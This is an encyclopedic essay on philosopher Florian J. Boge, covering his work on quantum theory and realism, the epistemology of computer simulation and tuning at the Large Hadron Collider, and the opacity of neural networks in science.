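# Florian J. Boge: a philosopher of science from quantum theory to machine learning

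## Training in philosophy and physics, and the work on quantum theory and realism

Florian J. Boge is a German philosopher of science with degrees in both philosophy and physics. He has been a junior professor at TU Dortmund since April 2023, working especially on how the philosophy of science bears on artificial intelligence. He wrote his doctorate on the interpretation of quantum theory, then joined a research unit on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. While in that unit, he turned to machine learning. His best-known claim is that a neural network can succeed in science by using features of the data that no scientist has identified.

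Boge has worked on three questions: what quantum theory describes, when a scientist can trust a computer simulation, and what people can learn from a neural network that predicts well. All three bear on scientific understanding, which means grasping why or how something happens rather than only predicting that it will. A computer simulation is a program that calculates how a modelled system behaves from a description of that system. A deep neural network, which can work without such a description, is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. Training automatically fits these numbers to data by minimizing a quantity called the loss function, which is the objective that the developers give the network.

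An older dispute about scientific realism underlies all this. Realism is the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes it as a positive attitude towards the content of our best theories and models. Boge has argued against realism for much of his career, largely because of quantum theory.

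### Education

Boge began studying philosophy, prehistory and Scandinavian studies in Bonn in 2005, according to the vita on TU Dortmund's *Prof. Dr. Florian J. Boge* page. He moved to Düsseldorf the next year and completed a BA in philosophy and linguistics in 2008 and an MA in philosophy in 2012. Gerhard Schurz was the main supervisor of both theses, according to Boge's profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. The BA thesis was about the value of scepticism, and the MA thesis was about tropes and their relation to quantum mechanics.

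A trope is a particular instance of a property, so the redness of one apple and the redness of another are distinct tropes that merely resemble each other. Bertrand Russell had objected that resemblance must itself be a universal, which defeats the theory, or else resemblances must resemble other resemblances, which leads to an infinite regress. Boge proposed a solution in his first paper, *Tropes With a Kantian Flavor* (2014), and Kant has continued to influence his work.

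Boge studied physics after philosophy, working towards a BSc in Cologne from 2013 to 2016, when he already had both Düsseldorf degrees. He worked on his doctorate during the same period. His BSc thesis, *On Probabilities in the Many Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Boge 2016), dealt with a problem with that interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains that, on this view, every possible outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in its own world. It is then unclear what it means for one outcome to have a probability of one third. The physicists Rochus Klesse and Claus Kiefer supervised the thesis. Boge also spent part of 2016 at Oxford, and he received his doctorate from Cologne in 2017 under Kiefer and the philosopher Andreas Hüttemann.

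### Does the quantum state describe the world?

Boge's doctoral thesis and 2018 book, both titled *Quantum Mechanics Between Ontology and Epistemology*, are about the quantum state, the mathematical object from which physicists calculate the probabilities of measurement results. Left alone, the state changes smoothly according to a fixed law. If a particle is in a superposition of "up" and "down", that law puts the measuring device into a superposition of showing "up" and showing "down". Experimenters only ever see one of the two, and this conflict is called the measurement problem.

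An obvious way out is to treat the quantum state as a description of what somebody knows about the particle, not of the particle itself. The sudden change on measurement is then a change of information and needs no physical mechanism. Harrigan and Spekkens (2007), in *Einstein, incompleteness, and the epistemic view of quantum states*, made the distinction between the two views precise. If the complete physical condition of a system, whatever that may be, always fits only one pure quantum state (one that is not itself a mixture of others), the quantum state is part of reality. If some physical conditions fit several quantum states, the quantum state can represent knowledge, much as two forecasts with different chances of rain can both fit the same wet afternoon.

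*ψ-Epistemic Models, Einsteinian Intuitions, and No-Gos* (Boge 2016), an early critical study, distinguishes two versions of the view that the quantum state represents our knowledge. In what Boge calls the "Einstein epistemic" version, there is an underlying reality whose definite properties are called hidden variables, and the quantum state expresses our partial ignorance of it. The "Bohr epistemic" version does not assume such a reality. The Einstein version is the one that preserves common sense, but Boge judges its prospects mostly negatively.

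One of his examples, which goes back to Schrödinger, is a particle on a spring with a fixed total energy. In classical physics, the particle can only get so far from the centre, because beyond that point its energy of motion would have to be negative. Yet quantum mechanics gives a non-zero probability of finding it further out. So we can't simply picture a crowd of ordinary particles, each with a definite but unknown position and speed.

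Newer models, in which the measuring device plays an active part, do better. A toy model by Robert Spekkens even reproduces some interference effects, in which a device placed in one arm of an apparatus changes where a photon arrives, although on this view the photon may have gone through the other arm. The model does this by giving the empty arm a physical state, which the device can alter. Boge argues that its defenders face a dilemma. If they borrow this "vacuum state" from quantum field theory, they lose the local explanation they wanted, because the vacuum in that theory has long-distance correlations built into it. If they invent a new kind of vacuum instead, they replace one puzzle with another. The toy model is also local by construction, so by Bell's theorem it cannot reproduce all the correlations that quantum theory predicts.

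In the book, Boge goes through hidden variables, Bohmian mechanics (particles guided by a wave), theories in which the state physically collapses, and many worlds, and finds no clear winner. He then considers approaches that concern knowledge and do without hidden variables, mainly QBism, which treats the quantum state as one agent's personal degrees of belief, and Richard Healey's pragmatist view. He finds both appealing but incomplete. He proposes instead an internal realism in the sense of Hilary Putnam and Kant, on which questions about what exists can be asked and answered only within a conceptual scheme.

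### The Frauchiger-Renner theorem

If quantum states have to do with knowledge, it matters whether people who use quantum theory can reason consistently about what others know. Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner published a theorem in 2018 that seems to show they can't. In *Quantum information vs. epistemic logic*, Boge (2019) reconstructed its proof to find out which assumptions it needs.

The setting extends a thought experiment by Eugene Wigner. In Wigner's version, a friend makes a measurement inside a sealed laboratory while Wigner, outside, uses quantum theory to describe the whole laboratory, including the friend. The extended version has two friends, Amanda and Gustavo, and two outsiders, Chris and David.

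1. Amanda measures a qubit (a two-state quantum system) that gives 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If she gets 0, she sends Gustavo a second qubit in state 0. If she gets 1, she sends it in an equal superposition of 0 and 1.
2. Gustavo measures the qubit he receives and gets 0 or 1.
3. Chris measures Amanda's whole laboratory, her memory included, with "ok" and "fail" as the possible results.
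4. David does the same with Gustavo's laboratory.
5. If Chris and David both have "ok", they stop. Otherwise everyone starts again.

After step 2, the two laboratories, seen from outside, are in the joint state (|0,0⟩ + |1,0⟩ + |1,1⟩)/√3, with Amanda's result written first and Gustavo's second. "Ok" stands for the combination (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 of a laboratory's two conditions, and "fail" for (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The amplitude for a double "ok" is (1 − 1 + 1)/(2√3). Squaring it gives a probability of 1/12, so the experiment should stop at some point.

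Suppose it has. Chris got "ok", so Gustavo cannot have had 0, because the two terms in which he has 0 cancel. Gustavo therefore had 1, which he can only get if Amanda sent the superposition, so Amanda had 1 as well. But a superposed qubit leaves Gustavo's laboratory in exactly the "fail" condition, which makes David certain to get "fail", and this contradicts his actual result of "ok".

The argument uses four rules:

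- Q: an agent can be certain of a result to which quantum theory gives probability 1.
- C: an agent who is certain that another agent, reasoning with the same theory, is certain of a result can be certain of it too.
- S: an agent who is certain of a result must deny being certain of its opposite.
- U: an agent can apply the smooth quantum law to any system except herself, and that includes other people.

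Nuriya Nurgalieva and Lídia del Rio had already put the argument into modal logic and concluded that such logic is inadequate in quantum settings. Boge wanted to know which part of the logic the proof uses. In this logic, an agent knows something if it is true in every possible world that she can't rule out. The system T adds that whatever she knows is true, or equivalently that she never rules out the actual world. Boge shows that S and C both follow in T, given a suitable link between probability 1 and knowledge. S would follow from weaker assumptions, but C requires that what an agent knows is true, because if Amanda can be certain and wrong, Gustavo isn't justified in adopting her certainty. The proof therefore requires agents to have knowledge, and not just the certainty that Frauchiger and Renner speak of.

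Boge's stronger theorem, FR*, is meant to block this apparent escape. The escape looks available because many people read probability 1 as complete confidence, which can be mistaken, and because rule C has counterexamples in the usual logic of certainty (KD45). FR* assumes only that each agent, in any world, regards at least one world as possible. The troublesome combination of results has probability 1/12, so Chris and David can't be certain that it won't happen, and in every world they regard a world where it happens as possible. In that troublesome world, Amanda is certain that David won't get "ok", so she regards some world where he gets "fail" as possible. In the "fail" world, David has seen his result and regards only "fail" worlds as possible. But he must also regard the troublesome world, where he gets "ok", as possible, because he does so in every world. This is a contradiction,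 and deriving it doesn't require any agent to adopt another's certainty.

This proof seems weaker than the reconstruction of the original one. David's uncertainty comes from the state before the experiment and his certainty from his result afterwards, but the formalism doesn't record when an agent is certain of something. One person measuring one superposed qubit therefore already raises the same problem, because the initial state makes her uncertain of the result and the measurement makes her certain of it. Boge decided against a logic that tracks how knowledge changes because it would complicate the formalism while adding few insights, but it might have added one about FR*.

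His discussion of the ways out doesn't depend on FR*. He thinks U is at fault. Wigner's early view was that conscious beings are not just physical systems, which requires a dualism of mind and matter that few philosophers now accept. QBists can reject U without this dualism, by declining to apply quantum theory to other reasoners without saying that those reasoners are made of anything special. Healey objects that Amanda may use her simple description of the qubit only where its correlations with other things can be neglected, and here they can't, since Chris measures her laboratory before David gets his result. Many-worlds theorists and Bohmians can say that Amanda should have included herself in the calculation. Since there are so many independent grounds for rejecting U, it seems premature to give up the logic.

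### The neo-Kantian view

Healey has written that "quantum theory has no physical ontology", and QBists make similar claims. In *Quantum Reality: A Pragmaticized Neo-Kantian Approach* (2021; abstract on PhilPeople), Boge asks how people who hold such views can still talk meaningfully about physical reality. He sees a danger that they will have to bring back hidden variables, against their own intentions.

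His alternative takes up Hans Reichenbach and Michael Friedman's idea that some principles of a theory are constitutive, meaning that they fix what counts as an object of the theory rather than report facts about objects. Friedman's standard example is Newton's laws of motion, without which "force" and "acceleration" would have no definite meaning in the law of gravity. Kant thought that such principles held for all time, but Reichenbach and Friedman let them change when theories change. Boge looks for constitutive elements in quantum theory. On this approach, talk of physical reality gets its meaning from the framework, and the quantum state need not depict anything.

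A follow-up, *Back to Kant! QBism, Phenomenology, and Reality from Invariants* (Boge 2022), applies the approach to QBism. If a quantum state is only my degree of belief, it is unclear how I can coherently infer that other people and an external world exist, or how my talk about that world gets its meaning. Boge thinks phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, helps to some extent, and turns to Kant for the rest. An ordinary realist will find the result unsatisfying, since "reality" here means reality as our concepts make it available to us, rather than reality independent of those concepts.

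### Against scientific realism

Four papers extend the argument from quantum theory to science in general. The usual argument for realism, the no-miracles argument, is that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory weren't at least roughly true. Colin Howson objected that this is a base-rate fallacy. If one theory in a thousand is true, true theories always succeed, and 5 per cent of false ones succeed too, then a successful theory has only about a 2 per cent chance of being true. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann tried to defend the argument by considering how often theories succeed across a whole research field. *An Argument Against Global No Miracles Arguments*, which Boge published in 2018 (abstract on PhilArchive), opposes defences of this type.

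The usual argument against realism, the pessimistic induction, is that many successful past theories turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. Realists tend to respond by believing only the "working posits", the parts of a theory that produced its success. In *Incompatibility and the Pessimistic Induction* (2021), Boge replies that working posits sometimes contradict one another, so their truth can't be the general explanation of success.

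*The Positive Argument Against Scientific Realism* (2023) returns to quantum physics. Other sciences owe much of their success to physics, and the rest of physics owes much of its success to quantum physics. If quantum physics probably gives no approximately true explanations, explanations in these other fields are also in doubt. A realist can grant that nobody knows what the quantum state represents and still believe what chemists say about the shape of a molecule, as long as that claim holds under every serious interpretation of quantum physics. The argument therefore depends on how much these explanations rely on the disputed part of quantum physics.

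*Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* (2025) argues from probability rather than quantum theory. Boge starts from the fact that a hypothesis can never be more probable than something it implies. If the probability of one implication starts at 0.3 and no evidence ever raises it, the probability of the whole hypothesis stays at or below 0.3, however many experiments agree with its predictions.

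1. Evidence reaches the parts of a general hypothesis only through the whole. Maxwell's equations imply that fields of a certain kind exist. That claim alone predicts nothing about a measurement near a wire, so the measurement leaves its probability where it was. Only together with the equations that relate the fields does it predict anything.
2. Confirmation of the whole passes down to a part only if the evidence doesn't support, at least equally well, a rival hypothesis without that part.
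3. Typically there is such a rival.
4. So the evidence typically can't raise our confidence in a general hypothesis above the confidence we already had in its least probable part.

Boge makes the same case for the Price equation in evolutionary biology and for plate tectonics, though he admits that the challenge is weaker for plate tectonics. A realist should object to step 3. The history of science contains many rival theories, but it is hard to name a currently credible rival to plate tectonics that does without the plates.

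Boge again considers the selective realist's reply that if a posit survives several changes of theory, the evidence for all those theories counts in its favour. He answers that, by step 1, none of that evidence supports the posit directly. The realist is instead relying on the posit's survival, which is a fact about the history of theories and a "meta-empirical" kind of evidence. Realists must either accept evidence of this kind or give up the reply. Boge thinks the controversial status of such evidence counts against selective realism. He concedes, however, that the dilemma by itself is not specifically anti-realist, and a realist who already takes a theory's track record seriously may not much mind accepting such evidence. He also says that he remains enthusiastic about science and regards its practical success as an excellent reason for doing it.

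## Computer simulation at the Large Hadron Collider: the Wuppertal years

While Boge was writing several of his papers against realism, his job was to study how physicists gain knowledge from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). From 2017 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Wuppertal and RWTH Aachen, in a research unit of philosophers, historians, sociologists and physicists. The Wuppertal philosopher Gregor Schiemann was the unit's spokesperson. The German Research Foundation (DFG) set the unit's term at 2016 to 2025, according to its page *The Epistemology of the Large Hadron Collider*. An announcement of the same title on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports put the budget for the first three years at 2.5 million euros. Many physicists expected a major change in the foundations of their field, and the unit wanted to find out whether they had good reason to.

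Boge worked in B1, one of the unit's six projects, which studied how simulation affects the standing of LHC data as evidence. The University of Wuppertal's *The impact of computer simulations and machine learning* page lists Schiemann, the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand and the physicist Christian Zeitnitz as the project's leaders. The physicist Michael Krämer also led it for a time, and Paul Grünke, with whom Boge also wrote about simulation and machine learning, was a doctoral student. Boge was a visiting scholar at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study in 2018. According to the University of Wuppertal's *Dr. Florian J. Boge* page, he combined a half-time interim professorship in philosophy of science at Wuppertal with a half-time postdoctoral post in the winter semester of 2022/23. He then left for Dortmund.

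### From a collision to a published mass

The mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, is a good example of a result that depends on simulation. A top quark decays within about 10⁻²⁵ seconds, so no device can weigh it, and physicists have to work backwards from the debris. One method, which Corcella, Franceschini and Kim (2017), in *Fragmentation Uncertainties in Hadronic Observables for Top-quark Mass Measurements*, discuss, goes roughly like this:

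1. Two protons collide and produce a top quark and its antiparticle. The top quark decays into a W boson and a bottom quark.
2. The bottom quark radiates gluons, the carriers of the strong force, in a cascade called the parton shower. The quarks and gluons then combine into composite particles called hadrons, a process called hadronization.
3. The surviving particles leave electrical signals in the detector, and software reconstructs the event from them. Physicists use simulated events, for which they know what happened, to improve the reconstruction.
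4. They select suitable events and plot a quantity that depends on the top mass. Here it is the combined mass of three leptons (electrons or muons), one from the W boson and two from a J/ψ particle that came from the bottom quark.
5. They run an event generator, a program that simulates collisions, with several different input values for the top mass, and simulate the detector's response. Each input value gives a histogram, which serves as a template.
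6. They find the mass whose template best fits the real histogram, after allowing for background events, which they also estimate with simulations.
7. They repeat the analysis with other simulation models and settings, and count the spread of the answers as part of the uncertainty.

Physicists then combine results from different decays and colliders. The first combination of LHC results with those of the Tevatron, an American collider, gave 173.34 ± 0.76 GeV (a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV).

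The simulations also depend on the experiments. *General-purpose event generators for LHC physics* (2011) explains that measurements of known processes are used to check the generators and set their adjustable parameters. Krämer, Schiemann and Zeitnitz later wrote a paper on whether such experiments need simulations at all.

### How the models fit together

A full LHC simulation combines many models. *Polycratic hierarchies and networks* (Boge and Zeitnitz 2020) examines how they are connected in ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments. The philosopher Eric Winsberg had described simulation as a hierarchy with a theory at the top. Researchers apply the theory to a kind of system, add the particular conditions, turn the equations into a form a computer can solve, and interpret the output. Many of these steps require assumptions that don't follow from the theory.

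This works quite well for the parton shower, which programs calculate from approximations in quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force. It works less well for hadronization, because QCD calculations break down at low energies. String models treat the field between two separating quarks as an elastic string, which stores energy until it breaks and new quarks form at the break. Physicists can't derive this picture from QCD, so it has to be placed beside the theory at the top of the hierarchy. For some nuclear collisions in the detector material, the hierarchy has no theory at the top, and the program interpolates between measured values. Boge and Zeitnitz call a hierarchy "polycratic" when several elements share the top position.

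Even a corrected hierarchy describes only how physicists build one component. It doesn't explain how they justify a conclusion about the top quark, because they can't compare a simulated top quark with detector data until the simulation also includes the shower, the hadrons and the detector. These components also affect one another. The energy at which the simulated shower stops influences hadronization in some models, and physicists choose that energy partly based on what a detector could resolve. Boge and Zeitnitz conclude that the models form a network and that physicists have to test event generators largely as wholes. Physicists can test parts of the detector simulation separately, though, for example by firing particles at thin foils of detector material.

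If a simulation can only be tested as a whole, it is hard to tell which part caused an error. Winsberg and Johannes Lenhard found this problem in climate science. Boge and Zeitnitz think particle physicists can handle it better, because they have a firmer theory of how the parts should connect and they test each new piece of code together with the rest. Their main source for the ATLAS tests is a design report from 2005, three years before the experiment began operating. The report is good evidence that ATLAS had a testing system, but weaker evidence that the system finds the errors that matter.

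### Argument or experiment?

Philosophers have long disagreed about what someone who runs a simulation is doing. Claus Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, says that the person is carrying out an argument, with the model's equations and starting conditions as premises and the result as the conclusion. John Norton had said the same about thought experiments, and he and Beisbart defended the view for Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers and include the LHC's event generators. Beisbart argues that any simulation can be reconstructed as an argument that fully captures what we can learn from it. If thinking can extend to devices outside the head, running the program amounts to going through that argument.

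Some philosophers count computer simulations as experiments. Beisbart (2018), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, replies that an experimenter intervenes in a system and observes how it reacts. People who run simulations usually don't observe the computer's hardware, and they don't intervene in the system they are simulating. They also have too much control for an experiment, because their assumptions already determine how the simulated system will react. Beisbart argues that simulations resemble experiments because they often model possible experiments.

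Boge sides, with reservations, with those who treat simulations as experiments. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* (2018) grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but denies that people use them or learn from them as they do with arguments. Boge calls them "surrogate experiments", in which the researcher knowingly experiments on a computer, which is the wrong kind of system but has a usable connection to the right one. He agrees with Beisbart that the target system can't surprise anyone in a simulation, because anything unexpected is caused by the model or the machine.

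Boge objects that Beisbart, by treating computer simulations as mere stand-ins for experiments, separates them arbitrarily from other kinds of simulation. But there seems to be a reason for the separation. Water in a scale model of a harbour follows laws that nobody programmed, so it can reveal a mistake in the researcher's theory of water. From a computer, the researcher can learn only what follows from the theory, or that the program or the machine has a fault. Since Boge accepts that the target contributes nothing, much of the remaining dispute is about how broadly to use the word "experiment".

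*How to infer explanations from computer simulations* (Boge 2019) examines how researchers can learn about a target system by running a different system, the computer. Researchers start with a model of the target, replace its continuous equations with discrete steps, write these as code, and compile the code into instructions that change the machine's physical state. To learn about the target, they have to work back through these stages. Any stage can lose or distort information, for instance when the code merges states that the equations distinguish.

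*Varying the explanatory span* (2019) defends a different account, in which the simulation model explains the results of the simulation. Boge argues that the further step from these results to the world is often an abduction, an inference to a hypothesis because it would explain what we observe. Such an inference is risky when researchers have adjusted the model until it fits, which is normal practice at the LHC.

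### Three kinds of robustness

*Why trust a simulation?* (Boge 2021) addresses this risk. A result is robust if it stays the same when researchers change the way they obtain it. Following the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, Boge thinks each change that leaves the result the same rules out one way it could be an artefact. He distinguishes three kinds of robustness in LHC results.

Conceptual robustness means that a result holds when the modelling assumptions change. Physicists can replace a string model of hadronization with a cluster model, in which quarks gather into short-lived neutral clumps, and treat the difference between the results as an uncertainty. With this wider margin, the result no longer depends strongly on either model. However, Boge and Zeitnitz report that the two types of model have grown more alike as physicists adapted them to better data. Agreement between them is therefore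 less impressive than agreement between independently developed models would be.

A result is methodologically robust if it holds when physicists change how they use simulated data in the analysis. The alternative to templates is the matrix element method, in which physicists calculate as much as possible from theory and use a function to describe the detector's response. Boge notes in *Tune In and Find Out*, his short essay on the paper, that they usually fit that function to simulated data. An error in the detector simulation could therefore affect both methods.

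Parametric robustness means that the result still holds when the values of the model's free parameters change. These parameters are numbers that the model does not specify and that physicists fit to data.

Boge claims only that robustness supports the experimental result, not that the models that help to produce it are roughly right. This seems correct for hadronization, since the string and cluster models give conflicting accounts of the same process and can't both be accurate. *Grounds for trust* (2019) comes close to the stronger claim, arguing that if sufficiently different models share a property and the real system has it too, the core structure of the simulation very likely corresponds to the real causes. How much evidence robustness provides is controversial, as Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) explain in *Robustness analysis*.

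### Tuning and the threat of circularity

A model can have free parameters without being suspect. The Standard Model, the basic theory of particle physics, has 27 by Boge's count, but they appear to be physical quantities whose values are consistent across experiments. By contrast, the LHC experiments keep several sets of parameter values, which physicists call "tunes", for the same simulation model and use them for different purposes. Boge says that these models lack "inverse parametric robustness", meaning that the data from different experiments don't yield one stable set of values. He calls it inverse because it concerns the step from data to model rather than from model to result.

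Boge's main example comes from Corcella and his co-authors. Generators normally come with parameters that fit earlier data, largely from electron-positron collisions, and these values may not suit messier proton collisions. Corcella and his co-authors calculated that physicists would have to know the relevant parameters to within 1 to 10 per cent to keep the resulting uncertainty in the top quark's mass below 0.5 GeV. They proposed tuning the generator *in situ*, on the same top-quark data used to measure the mass.

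Assuming a top quark mass to tune the generator, and then using the generator to measure that mass, looks circular, because physicists may just get their assumption back. The proposed remedy is to tune on "calibration observables", quantities that respond to the generator's parameters but hardly at all to the top quark mass.

A simplified case with one parameter shows why this helps. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in the parameter changes the calibration observable by *a* per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in the mass changes it by *b* per cent. For the observable that gives the mass, let the corresponding changes be *d* and *c* per cent. If the assumed mass is 1 per cent too high, tuning compensates by shifting the parameter by −*b*/*a* per cent. The measured mass then comes out too high by *bd*/(*ac*) per cent.

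If *bd* equals *ac*, the measured mass is just the assumed mass, and the measurement is completely circular. With the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = 0.05, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, an assumed mass that is wrong by 1 GeV shifts the result by only 0.01 GeV. Physicists can also fit the mass and the parameters together, which Corcella and colleagues suggest as an ultimate strategy. They then don't need to assume a mass, just as one can solve two equations for two unknowns.

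So tuning on the same data need not be circular, but it still depends on the simulation, because physicists use generators to work out how sensitive each observable is. If a generator is wrong about *b*, they may choose a bad calibration observable without noticing. Corcella and colleagues gained some protection against this by studying two generators, one with a string model and one with a cluster model. Their method also requires measurements of the calibration observables to within 1 per cent.

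Ordinary tuning also has problems. *BROOD* (2021) describes it as inefficient and biased, and proposes automating the choice of data to leave less to personal judgement. Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) searched for all the parameter values consistent with the data instead of a single best fit. They point out that separate sets of values can give similar results, and that current methods usually handle this badly. This supports Boge's doubts about reading the parameters as physical quantities. But it also means that physicists who vary the parameters only around one best fit may overestimate how robust their result is.

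### Trusting a result without believing the model

Boge's solution is that physicists can trust a simulation to produce credible results without believing that its models describe what really happens. He compares tuning to adjusting the links in a pressure gauge. The links have to be right for the gauge to work, but they don't depict the gas. He likewise regards the models as "cognitive instruments", which help people draw inferences without faithfully representing reality.

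In *Models: Measuring or Cognitive Instruments?* (2025), Boge rejects the view, held by several philosophers including Margaret Morrison, that some models are measuring instruments. He argues that the measured system must cause the changes in a measuring instrument. He imagines a clairvoyant physicist who knows a system's states in advance and sets a dial to match them. The dial is always correct, but it measures nothing. Morrison had stressed that measurement is impossible without models. Boge replies that a coffee maker doesn't become a measuring instrument just because a technician can't work without coffee.

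Boge argues that his own comparison with the gauge does not support Morrison, because tuning a model and calibrating an instrument reduce error in different ways. Smaller detector cells change the physical contact with the particles, whereas a better model changes only what physicists infer from that contact. He adds that a cognitive instrument can provide understanding even if much of it is false, as long as it correctly represents the connections between observed things. His example is the ideal gas law, which engineers can use successfully under suitable conditions even though it rests on a model that is quite wrong about the interactions between gas particles.

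Result and model are hard to separate in measurements of the top-quark mass. The most precise measurements find the best-fitting value of the generator's own mass parameter, and Hoang (2025), in *On the Top Mass Parameter in Monte-Carlo Event-Generators*, asks what that parameter means. Varying tunes and models can show that the value is stable, but not which theoretical quantity it corresponds to. To settle that, physicists have to interpret part of the generator rather than just use it. They can avoid much of the problem by comparing the measured rate of top-quark production directly with QCD calculations, in which the mass has a clear theoretical meaning.

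## The turn to machine learning and the opacity of neural networks

Physicists at the LHC also use neural networks, for instance to pick out the rare collisions that interest them. Boge's LHC project, B1, studied both simulation and machine learning. The University of Wuppertal's *PROJECT B1* page lists his first papers on neural networks alongside *Why trust a simulation?*

Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, asked whether the opacity of simulations or of machine learning is fundamental. A computation is opaque when its users do not know everything about it that is relevant to their question, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Laplace's demon is an imagined being that knows the state of every particle and can calculate without limit, so it could complete a computation that is merely too long for people.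 Boge and Grünke described one kind of non-fundamental opacity for simulation and another for machine learning, and discussed whether scientists can overcome them. The opacity of simulations comes from complexity, which Grünke called a feature of all traditional experimental procedures in modern particle physics. Neural networks would therefore raise no new problem if complexity were the only source of their opacity.

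In 2020, the research unit held a workshop called "Machine Learning: Prediction Without Explanation?". Boge and Poznic (2021) reported in *Machine Learning and the Future of Scientific Explanation* that much of the workshop concerned how machine learning affects the concept and value of explanation. A special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* followed. *Minds and Machines Special Issue* (Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand 2022) introduces its essays, which deal with explanation in machine learning both inside and outside science.

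### Numbers without a meaning of their own

Boge's main argument about networks is in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, which appeared online in 2021. It starts from a very small network with two inputs, which computes

y = w·max(Wx + b, 0) + c.

Here x is the pair of inputs, and "max" replaces every negative number with 0. The entries of W, b, w and c are the adjustable numbers. Suppose training has set every entry of W to 1, with b = (0, −1), w = (1, −2) and c = 0.

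| Input x | Wx + b | After "max" | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0, a function logicians call "exclusive or". The inputs could stand for the truth of two statements or for two switches in a circuit, and the meaning of the output depends on which we choose. But the −2 in w doesn't stand for anything in either case. In the equation for a damped spring, by contrast, one symbol stands for the friction and another for the frequency. If a scientist uses the same equation for the concentration of a chemical, these symbols get new meanings. Boge concludes that a network's meaning comes entirely from how people interpret its inputs and outputs.

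One can read more into this example than Boge does. After "max", the first number counts the inputs that are 1, and the second is 1 only if both inputs are. The network therefore counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two. A referee made a similar objection about image networks, in which some units respond to edges or colours. Boge replied that models are tools of conscious agents, so an "internal model" doesn't exist until a scientist constructs it. This makes his claim weaker than it first sounds. He holds that the numbers have no meaning until somebody finds one, but leaves open how much people can find.

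This lack of content is different from a lack of realism. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation places black and white counters on a board and moves those with too few neighbours of their own colour. The model is very unrealistic, but its counters stand for people and its rule for their preferences, so it suggests how even mild preferences could divide a city. To learn about a mechanism from a network, scientists have to supply the concepts themselves. They must decide what the inputs and outputs mean, work out what the trained function represents, and use other knowledge to connect it to a mechanism.

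The philosopher Emily Sullivan disagrees with Boge and argues that networks represent their targets in much the same way as highly idealized toy models, since representation depends on people's interpretive practices and doesn't require close similarity. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, sides with Boge on standard networks. People match the parts of a toy model to parts of the world, but they simply let a standard network calculate an answer. Kieval's remedy is to build knowledge of the target into the network's architecture, which gives scientists some reason to think that what the network has learned corresponds to a real structure.

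### How a network learns and what it has learned

Boge distinguishes two dimensions of a network's opacity. H-opacity is not knowing how training changes the function the network computes. Boge regards this as continuous with the opacity of simulations. W-opacity is not knowing what the network has learned from the data, and he thinks simulations have nothing like it. People write the program that turns a simulation's starting values into results, but a network can pick up a pattern in the data that nobody put there or noticed.

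His evidence comes from particle physics. Boge discusses the limits of this evidence more fully in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024) than he did in 2021. Baldi and colleagues (2014) simulated collisions in which a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson decayed, and trained a deep network to tell them from background events. They gave it "low-level" quantities, such as a particle's momentum across the beam, or "high-level" quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that has already decayed. Simpler methods did much better with the high-level quantities. The deep network did well with the low-level quantities alone and improved only a little when given both. Baldi and colleagues concluded that it was discovering the information in the high-level quantities by itself.

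In a second test, with simulated supersymmetric particles, the deep network's advantage was smaller. The network also did worse with the high-level quantities alone than with the low-level ones alone, so Boge grants that this study leaves it somewhat unclear how the high-level quantities are connected to the network's success.

Chang and colleagues (2018) tested the connection more directly by removing information from the data. They weighted each simulated event by the inverse height of the histogram for a chosen quantity, which made that histogram flat. They called this "planing". The network's task was to detect a hypothetical particle, the Z′. When the simulated Z′ interacted equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, removing the mass information reduced the network to guessing. When it interacted only with left-handed particles, the network still did somewhat better than chance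 until Chang and colleagues also removed the difference in the angles at which electrons and positrons flew off.

This shows that the network's success depended on information about these quantities, but not that the network calculated a mass as a physicist would. Chang and colleagues had to choose which quantities to remove, and they could do this well because they had simulated the physics themselves.

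To show that the two dimensions are independent, Boge compares this study with one by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), who measured how much information each layer of a network held about its input and about the correct output during training. In one phase the layers gained information about the output, and in another they lost superfluous information about the input. Later work found that this result depends on the type of network, but Boge's comparison relies only on the method. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used arbitrary patterns of dots to learn about training, whereas Chang and colleagues learned about the data without considering training.

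Boge accepts that the two dimensions may still be connected in practice. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, study something close to h-opacity and expect that reducing it would also help people understand what a network has learned. They trace this opacity to three features of training: small differences in the starting numbers can grow, each adjustment affects later ones, and the result is sensitive to the training data. Since removing these features would fundamentally change how networks learn, some of the opacity may be permanent.

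As Doboszewski and Elder (2026) summarize in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Anders Søgaard instead distinguishes inference-opacity, which concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, from training-opacity, which concerns why its parameters have their values. To find the causes, Søgaard takes a model that people can understand, such as a small decision tree, and asks whether adding one property of neural networks would make it opaque. He concludes that great size is enough to cause inference-opacity, but parameters without a meaning are not. The exclusive-or network supports him, because four lines of arithmetic explain everything it does.

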